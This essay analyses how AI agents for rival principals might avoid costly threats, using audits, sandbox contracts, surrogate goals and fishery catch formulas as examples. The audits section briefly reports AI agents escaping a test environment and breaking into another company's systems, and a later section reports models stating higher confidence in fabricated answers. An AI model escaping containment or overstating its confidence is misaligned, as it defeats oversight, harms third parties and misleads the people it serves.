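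Language models can now read code, though with some errors. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models probably do better, but a small error rate still matters here. If Threatener predicts from Target's code that Target will concede, and such predictions are right 88% of the time, a commitment type expects $0.88\times20-0.12\times50=11.6$ from threatening, so it will accept a 12% chance of conflict.

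Reading an agent's code also helps only if that code controls the agent's behavior. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast programs, which people can inspect and test, with the opaque weights of a neural network. If Target's willingness to concede is encoded in its weights, reading its code will reveal little.

In Glass, each player submits a written description of its strategy instead of code. A language model reads both descriptions and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, every strategy except the one that always shared took the money when matched with the one that always took. But if both players use a rule such as "share if the other would share with me", the rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Principals who write "comply if the other complies" should say which outcome applies when both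 sides use that rule.

Partial knowledge of the other agent can help too. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a simulation where high-scoring strategies spread through a population.

### Audits

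An outside auditor could test Target on behalf of both principals, but what the auditor learns depends on its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only send a model inputs and see its outputs (black-box access), and that developers decide whether to grant even this.

Black-box access is a weak basis for trusting a principal that has a reason to cheat. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. Access to a model's internal layers mattered most when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power mattered more than access. An auditor of the procedure faces both problems, because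 it has to measure how Target responds to threats and check that the responses come from Target.

Recent practice falls well short of what this would need. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation into how OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

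Even a thorough audit covers only the agent that the auditor examined. Target's principal could retrain Target the next day, so the principals also need a way to check that the deployed agent is the audited one.

### Contracts that control actions

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do without changing the agent itself. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, run an agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects an agreed contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong.

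In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent can't spend more than 2,000 euros or send the passport to anyone but the consulate, regardless of its goals or whether someone has tricked it. The Airlock also holds a 300-euro fee and releases it without asking the family again once the agent proves the work is complete.

The same mechanism could hold Target's 20. The contract would release the money to Threatener on proof that Threatener had made the threat and that the frozen formula gives more than 0.2 on the shared record. Target's private credence would no longer matter, because Target would have no decision to make. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related tool, which attaches a short cryptographic proof to an action to show that it meets a formal rule. Such a proof could show that an agent computed the credence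 correctly, but it can't make an agent act.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, but the parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal description of what each action does in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract, but the threat game requires binding two agents. The method also doesn't bind a Threatener that can do its damage outside the Airlock.

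Better commitment tools can also cause conflict. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and learn of each other's commitments too late to change their own. In the threat game, a tool that binds Target to the procedure could also bind a bluffer to its threat, making the bluffer a commitment type. An old record would then understate how common commitment types are.

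### Giving more influence to the better predictor

Principals can also cooperate while keeping their different priors. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals who build one machine to act for both. They want an efficient policy, one that can't be improved for either without hurting the other.

Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of what the two principals expect, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that they agree on at the start. Each principal's expectation is itself a sum over everything the machine might observe, and each term counts in proportion to the probability that this principal gave to the observation. After observing $o$, the machine should therefore choose the action that maximises

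$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o],$$

where $P_i$, $E_i$ and $U_i$ are principal $i$'s probability, expectation and utility. In effect, the machine multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that this principal gave to what happened.

Suppose two principals start with equal weights and give credences of 0.15 and 0.35 to some event. If the event happens, their shares become

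$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.35}=30\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.35}{0.15+0.35}=70\%.$$

If it doesn't happen, the weights become 57% and 43%. After 40 new encounters, 6 of them with commitment types, the principal with a credence of 0.15 would have about 98% of the weight. Bayes' rule shifted weight between the experts' beliefs in the same way in the earlier example where they bargained over a rule, but here the weights also decide whose interests the machine serves.

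Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. If they instead adopted a common credence of 0.5 and kept equal weights, the robot would always split the cake and each would get 20.

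The efficient policy is a bet between the principals, and they can't both be right about it. If red and green are actually equally likely, each gets only 15 on average, which is worse than half a cake. So the policy is better than a common prior by the principals' own estimates, but it may not actually be better. Whether to prefer it depends on how much the principals trust their priors. If they regard those priors as arbitrary design choices, they have little reason to bet on them.

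The result also assumes that the principals already know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. Critch leaves open how to make honest reporting worthwhile. To get a larger starting weight, a principal may exaggerate how well it could do without an agreement. Compliance is also a problem, because a principal whose share has fallen to 2% has a strong reason to withdraw.

This approach suits allies who can build one machine together and discuss their beliefs openly, but Target and Threatener act separately and keep their beliefs secret.

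### Making conflict less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents interact that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have acted. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It does not require the agents to agree on their beliefs or report them truthfully.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which the second driver can drive on, swerve, or choose a third option, Concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better for them.

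Before playing, the drivers agree to each write down "drive on" or "swerve" and to follow a rule that sets their actions and payments based on what they wrote. If the first writes "drive on" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves and the first pays 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "drive on", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

| Drivers' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
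|---|---|---|
| Both drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First drives on, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second drives on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice looked better to a driver before still looks better. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both still write "drive on", but they will lose 2 instead of 9. This assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that an outsider can use such comparisons to choose between two games for others to play, without predicting how they will play.

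Rescaling payoffs like this can't help in the threat game. The agents get 0 and 0 if there is no threat, and −20 and +20 if there is a concession. Both outcomes are efficient, so a change that harms nobody must leave their payoffs as they are. A rescaling of this kind that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, including those of a carried-out threat. Burning money or paying each other doesn't solve this problem, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling an outsider a contract tied to the result works in nearly any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

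#### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* works better here. Target's principal makes its agent respond to some harmless act as if it were as bad as the real threat. For example, Threatener could threaten to burn its own money instead of threatening to attack Target. If a commitment type would lose 49 by burning the money and 50 by carrying out the real threat, it prefers the harmless threat. It is also only slightly more willing to make threats than before, since it needs to be 71.0% sure of a concession instead of 71.4%.

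If Target's credence is 0.15 and Threatener guesses 0.35, Threatener still threatens and Target still refuses. But Threatener then burns its money, and Target loses nothing instead of losing 100.

Credibility is a problem because a refusal now does no harm, so Target's principal would like its agent to refuse every threat. If Threatener suspects that the agent has been told to refuse, it will go back to the real threat. Target's agent must therefore act on a loss of 100 that its principal wouldn't suffer, just as a compliant agent must act on a credence that its principal doesn't hold.

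Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat, here a threat to burn money, in the same way as to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. Simply instructing the model to treat them alike worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, brought the responses closest together. A method using three prompts did almost as well. With the first prompt, the model detects a surrogate threat. With the second, it translates that threat into the ordinary one. With the third, which leaves out the original threat, it responds to the translation.

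The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In other scenarios, where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. The experiment measured only how the target of a threat responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal.

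#### Renegotiation

Agents that can read each other's programs have another option. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) adds a renegotiation step to each agent's program. The programs first compute the outcome of acting as planned. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. In the paper's example, two assistants each insist on a different time for a meeting, so no meeting would take place. Renegotiation moves them to a third time, which is neither assistant's first choice but which both prefer to not meeting.

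The agents might also disagree about which improvement to choose, so each program specifies a set of acceptable ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent can then secure at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the threat game, these payoffs would be −20 for Target and 0 for Threatener, which would result if, for instance, Target gave up 20 and Threatener didn't receive it.

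The proof assumes that agents know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't cover a Threatener with a secret type. Each agent must also be certain that others won't punish it for offering to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a guaranteed fallback gives the other side little to lose by bargaining harder. Its researchers think a more conditional offer would fix this, but they haven't confirmed it.

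#### Compared with a common prior

When a commitment type guesses 0.35 and Target's credence is 0.15, the arrangements give these payoffs:

| Arrangement | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −50 |
| Surrogate goal | 0 | −49 |
| Renegotiation | −20 | 0 |
| Common credence of 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Common credence above 0.2 | −20 | +20 |

Target does at least as well with a surrogate goal as with any common credence, while Threatener does better with any common credence. A common prior is better when the principals can agree on a record and a formula, because it removes the conflict as well as the harm to Target. If they can't agree, or if a carried-out threat would be so destructive that they can't accept even a small chance of the procedure failing, a surrogate goal is better. Principals can also use both, so that the surrogate goal limits the damage if a message gets lost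 or an agent disobeys.

However, making conflict less harmful can encourage threats. If renegotiation guarantees Threatener at least 0, a commitment type no longer risks losing 50 and has no reason not to make a threat. A Target that would have received no threat now loses 20. The improvement is safe only if the agents don't change their original plans because of it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it considers two versions of this condition. *Participation independence* means that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, while *foreknowledge independence* means that they don't depend on whether the agent expects it to. The second is harder to meet, since a developer who expects conflict to do little harm may train an agent years in advance to bargain more aggressively. The agenda doesn't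 settle which condition agents will insist on.

The main concern in the agenda is that people or AIs will rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group plans to test current models for such mistakes, study which early decisions cause them, and explain the risk to AI companies. It also plans to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research.

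A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal still has something to lose from a threat. Principals who want both a surrogate goal and a common prior should therefore settle the surrogate goal first.

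## Testing a procedure before relying on it

Governments that disagreed about the state of a whale or fish stock have sometimes agreed on a formula for setting catch limits instead of arguing over each new assessment. They decide in advance which data to use and how to calculate the limit from them. This resembles the shared-loss procedure, so the history of two such formulas gives some idea of how that procedure might work in practice.

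### The whaling formula

In the early 1980s, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) agreed to pause commercial whaling. One reason, according to Hammond and Donovan, was that scientists were too uncertain about the stocks to calculate safe catch limits with the methods they had. The IWC's Scientific Committee then compared several procedures on simulated whale populations and in 1991 chose one that Cooke had proposed. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) describes the core of that procedure, the Catch Limit Algorithm.

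The algorithm has two inputs: the number of whales caught each year, and survey estimates of the stock with their margins of error. It combines them with a simple population model:

$$P_{t+1}=P_t-C_t+1.4184\,\mu P_t\left(1-\Big(\frac{P_t}{P_0}\Big)^2\right).$$

Here $P_t$ is the number of whales at the start of year $t$, $C_t$ is the catch, $P_0$ is the number before whaling began, and $\mu$ measures how fast the stock can grow. For example, a stock of 10,000 whales that is at 74% of its original size, with $\mu=0.02$, would grow by 128 in a year without whaling.

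Nobody knows the true values of three quantities, so the algorithm starts with uniform distributions over fixed ranges:

- $\mu$ is between 0 and 0.05.
- The current stock is between 0 and 100% of its original size.
- The surveys count between 0 and 1.67 times as many whales as there really are.

The algorithm then updates these distributions on the surveys using Bayes' rule but gives the surveys only a sixteenth of their normal weight. If the surveys are 100 times as probable under one set of values as under another, the algorithm treats them as only $100^{1/16}\approx1.33$ times as probable.

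If the true values were known, the catch limit would be zero for a stock at or below 54% of its original size, and otherwise

$$3\mu\left(\frac{P_T}{P_0}-0.54\right)P_T,$$

where $P_T$ is the current stock. For the 10,000 whales above, this is 120. Since the values are uncertain, the algorithm calculates a probability distribution over catch limits and picks the point with about 41% of the probability below it (the exact figure is typically 0.4102).

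Like Target's decision, this rule has a threshold. The limit is zero whenever the probability that the stock is at or below 54% of its original size reaches 0.4102. With no surveys, the starting distribution puts that probability at 0.54, so the limit is zero and the burden of proof falls on countries that want to hunt whales.

#### Trials on simulated whales

In *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) describe testing the algorithm on a simulated whale stock, using a model that tracks age and sex and is more detailed than the algorithm's own. After 30 simulated years of whaling, the algorithm starts setting catch limits based on simulated surveys, usually done every five years. The simulation removes the number of whales allowed by each limit and continues.

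Many of the trials break the algorithm's assumptions. The algorithm treats past catches as accurate, but in some trials whalers reported only half of them. In others, the surveys count 50% too many whales, a disaster halves the stock every 50 years on average, or the number of whales the ocean can support falls by half over a century. One trial begins with 5% of the original stock. Aldrin and colleagues ran each of the basic trials 400 times and the others 100 times.

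Researchers also use one trial to *tune* the algorithm, which means adjusting a parameter until the median stock reaches a target. The traditional targets were 60%, 66% and 72% of the stock that the ocean can support, after 100 years. When Aldrin and colleagues ran the simulation for longer, the differences almost disappeared:

| Median stock after 100 years | Median stock after 300 years |
|---|---|
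| 60% | 73% |
| 66% | 74% |
| 72% | 76% |

A test that stopped after a century would have exaggerated how much the choice matters in the long run. The choice still matters to whalers in the meantime, because a lower target allows larger catches sooner.

#### What became of the algorithm

In its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure and barred changes to it unless the Commission instructed them. But it also barred its use until members had agreed on the rest of the scheme, including inspections to catch misreporting. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had seriously under-reported its catches.

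The IWC says that nobody has used the process for commercial whaling, although its regular reviews help to set quotas for indigenous subsistence hunting. But Aldrin and colleagues report that Norway uses the algorithm for minke whales outside the IWC's quota-setting. Japan, which resumed commercial whaling in 2019, also uses it. The Fisheries Agency of Japan describes a minke limit for 2022 onwards that uses a tuning level of 0.6, the most permissive of the three traditional targets. So an interested party can still be free to choose a setting even when the formula is fixed.

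### The tuna formula

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a total catch for its members. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that the commission struggled for almost a decade to agree on that total because its scientists' assessments of the stock were so uncertain. Members began work on a formula for setting the catch in 2002 and adopted one in 2005, a compromise between those who wanted to take more risk with the stock and those who wanted less. They never used it, because they soon found that fishers might have substantially under-reported past catches, and the scientists had to start again almost from the beginning.

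In 2009 the members gave themselves a strong reason to finish the formula. CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) records that if they had none by 2012, the catch would fall to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes unless they decided otherwise. That would have been a cut of more than a third from the limit at the time, 9,449 tonnes.

By 2011 the scientists had two preferred formulas and found it hard to choose between them. They recommended combining them in the *Bali Procedure*, which calculates a catch from each formula and takes the average. CCSBT (2012) lists two main sources of data for the procedure. One is the number of fish that longline boats catch per 1,000 hooks, which indicates how many adults there are. The other is an aerial survey in which trained spotters fly along 15 lines over the Great Australian Bight and estimate the size of schools of young tuna.

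Let $T$ be the current total catch and $\lambda$ the yearly trend in the adult stock over the last seven years. The first candidate is

$$T_1=\begin{cases}T(1+3\lambda) & \text{if the stock is growing},\\ T(1-1.5|\lambda|) & \text{if it is shrinking}.\end{cases}$$

The second formula is $T_2=\tfrac12(T+CJ)$, where $C$ is a target catch that rises with the adult stock and $J$ adjusts for the number of young fish. If $j$ is the recent number of young fish divided by its historical average, then $J=j^{0.25}$ when $j$ is at least 1 and $J=j^{1.75}$ when $j$ is below 1. The formula therefore cuts the catch sharply when there are few young fish but raises it only slightly when there are many.

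Suppose $T$ is 10,000 tonnes, $C$ is 12,000 and the adult stock is growing by 2% a year. The first candidate is 10,600. If young fish are 20% below average, the second candidate is about 9,060 and the new catch is 9,830. If they are 20% above average, the second is about 11,280 and the new catch is 10,940.

The scientists tuned the formula to give a 70% chance of rebuilding the spawning stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. They calculated this chance over a weighted set of rival models that differed in their natural death rates and in how they interpreted the catch data. Choosing the weights raised the same issues as the earlier disputes over models and starting weights, but the members only had to settle them for the tests, without agreeing on which model was right.

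#### Catches and recovery

The total catch has more than doubled since the members adopted the formula. The figures come from CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure* (2019), CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) and the CCSBT's notes on its October 2026 meeting:

| Years | Limit in tonnes per year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2011, before the formula | 9,449 |
| 2012 | 10,449 |
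| 2013 | 10,949 |
| 2014 | up to 12,449 |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 |

The stock grew at the same time. According to the 2019 document, the spawning stock was about 5% of its original size before the recovery and about 13% after it. The CCSBT's later assessments use a slightly different measure, total reproductive output, which rose from 23% of its original level in 2023 to 28% in 2026 (range 21% to 37%). Nobody can say how much of this recovery is due to the formula, because there is no similar stock without an agreed formula to compare it with.

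The Bali Procedure was successful, but it lost one of its inputs when the members ended the aerial survey in 2017, so in 2019 they adopted a replacement called the Cape Town Procedure. CCSBT (2025) lists the new procedure's data as catch rates, estimates of two-year-old fish from gene tagging, and estimates of adults from finding close relatives among sampled fish. The CCSBT explains that the scientists also included plausible unreported catches in the models they used to test the procedure. This directly addresses the problem that made the 2005 formula fail.

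Members can depart from the formula's result only because of information the formula doesn't already use. In 2026 the scientists judged an unusually high catch rate to be an exceptional circumstance, but they kept the recommended catch because they considered the risk to the stock low.

The members still quarrelled over their shares. They had planned to decide in 2025 on the total catch for 2027–2029 and how to divide it, but couldn't reach a decision, according to CCSBT's *Provisional Agenda* (2026). They held two workshops on the division and settled the matter in October 2026, adopting the total that the formula had given a year earlier.

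### What the quotas reveal about credences

These formulas are good evidence that rivals can agree on a calculation and act on its results for years, but weaker evidence that they can share a credence. If one tuna-fishing country thinks the stock is at 20% of its original level and another thinks it is at 35%, both can accept a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes without either changing its estimate.

The whaling algorithm calculates probabilities, but they needn't be anyone's beliefs. A scientist who trusted the starting distributions and the surveys would have no reason to give the surveys only a sixteenth of their weight. The IWC's scientists did so because it made the catch limits more robust in the trials. Target and Threatener could likewise treat their common credence as a number that leads to acceptable actions. This makes the credence easier to agree on, but Target would still have a reason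 to ignore it when its private credence differed.

The conflict of interest is also smaller in fishing than in the threat game. Every tuna-fishing country gains from a larger sustainable catch and loses if the stock collapses, whereas any credence that helps Threatener hurts Target. The tuna formula also can't change the catch by more than 3,000 tonnes at a time, which limits the damage from one bad year of data. In the threat game, one additional case can push the credence above 0.2 and make Target lose the full 20.

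### Testing the threat procedure

Principals can use the method even though their problem is harder. They would simulate many possible worlds, including some that violate the formula's assumptions, and run the formula many times in each. Each principal could add the worlds that worry it most. They would record how often the credence falls on the wrong side of the threshold, who gains from those errors, and how often the agents fail to adopt the same number.

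The formula in the running example is simple enough that we can calculate its results exactly. Both agents adopt the share of commitment types among 40 refused threats as their credence, and Target concedes if it is above 0.2. The formula gives the wrong result when this credence and the true share fall on opposite sides of 0.2.

| World | True share | Chance of error | Who gains from the error |
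|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 cases are independent | 0.15 | 14% | Threatener |
| The 40 cases are independent | 0.25 | 30% | Target |
| The cases come from 8 developers, and all 5 agents from each developer are of the same type | 0.15 | 34% | Threatener |
| Threatener adds three staged commitments | 0.15 | 57% | Threatener |
| Half of all carried-out threats go unrecorded | 0.25 | 89% | Target |

The last three worlds, which break the formula's assumptions, have the highest error rates. A longer record would reduce errors in the first three worlds but make them more likely in the last, because the recorded share would settle near 0.14 and Target would almost always refuse.

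The principals could adjust the formula, for example by raising the credence to allow for unrecorded cases. But any upward adjustment helps Threatener in every world, so the principals would first have to agree on how much weight to give each world, as the tuna scientists did with their models.

The simulator must also drop some messages to measure how often agreement fails. Suppose the true share is 0.15, the record grows from 40 cases to 50, and only Threatener receives the update. In about 3% of runs, Threatener's number will be above 0.2 while Target's is not, and a commitment type will then carry out its threat. If only Target receives the update, the same mismatch occurs in about 4% of runs.

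Detecting rare failures requires many runs. To be 95% confident that agents carry out threats in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the principals would need about 3,000 runs with no threat carried out. With 1,000 runs, the number in Clifton's simulation of averaging with a tolerance, they could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

### Experiments with AI agents

A simulator also needs realistic agents. If the principals plan to use language models, they need to know how well a model's stated probabilities fit the facts, whether those probabilities change when the model has a stake in the outcome, and how closely different models agree.

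Some models state more confidence in answers they have made up than in correct ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) answered factual questions and said how confident they were. On a scale where 1 means that confidence separates correct answers from fabrications perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing, the four families scored between 0.28 and 0.36. At 0.28, a fabrication gets the higher confidence in about 72% of pairs of one fabrication and one correct answer. Stronger models may do better, but principals shouldn't assume that a model's stated credence reflects what it knows.

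Betting may reveal more about how far to trust an agent's answers. In a pilot experiment in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their answers and saw a running score. Answers with bets of at least 40,000 coins were correct about 99% of the time, while those with very small bets were much less reliable. Betting improved overall accuracy only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

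These bets rewarded accuracy, so they don't test whether a model would misstate a probability to get a better deal. A direct test would give models from two developers the same 40 cases and ask each model for the chance that the next Threatener is committed. Each model would have no role in some runs, advise Target in others, and advise Threatener in the rest. Comparing a model's answers across roles would show how much a stake changes them, and comparing the two models in the same role would show how closely they agree. If a model's answers usually vary by about 0.1 from run to run, roughly 63 runs per role would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05.

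The researchers would also have to report how often 0.2 lies between the two models' answers, since a difference can cause a conflict only in those cases.

#### When agents see different games

Anwar and colleagues tested how well agents trained with imperfect copies of a task coordinate. In their simplest game, two agents each choose one of three levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, which is 5 on average, and if they pull different ones, they lose 2. Each agent sees only its own version of the rewards, which contains random errors.

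Suppose three levers have rewards of 7, 5 and 3. The first agent sees them correctly, but the second sees 5, 8 and 3. If each pulls the lever that looks best, the first pulls the lever worth 7, the second pulls the lever worth 5, and both lose 2. If they agreed always to pull the first lever, they would earn 5 on average without using any information about the rewards. If both saw the true rewards, they could earn about 6.7.

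Anwar and colleagues also tried a 16-round version of this game, in which each agent sees the other's last move, and two games on a grid. They trained agents in three ways and then paired agents that had trained separately:

- Agents that trained only with themselves coordinated well with copies of themselves but usually badly with others.
- Agents that trained with a fixed level of error coordinated well with partners whose errors were of the same size. When one agent saw the game more clearly than the other, they did only as well as if both had the worse view.
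- Agents that trained with many levels of error could take advantage of the better view. In the 16-round game, one agent saw the exact rewards and the other saw them with very large errors, yet they did about as well as if both had seen them exactly.

The third kind of agent does better because it can learn from its partner's moves, and its advantage largely disappears in the one-round game. The threat game is closer to the one-round game because Threatener learns how Target responds only when it is too late to withdraw the threat. The lever-pullers also want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other with its moves.

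One result is more encouraging for principals who can't agree on which situations their agents are likely to face. In the 16-round game, agents trained as if every set of rewards were equally likely coordinated about as often as agents trained on the true distribution. Anwar and colleagues warn that this may depend on how similar the assumed distribution is to the true one. Agents also coordinated well even when they had only a rough idea of how large their partner's errors were.

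Training only one of the agents on many levels of error hardly helped, so both principals have to build agents that cope well with misunderstandings.
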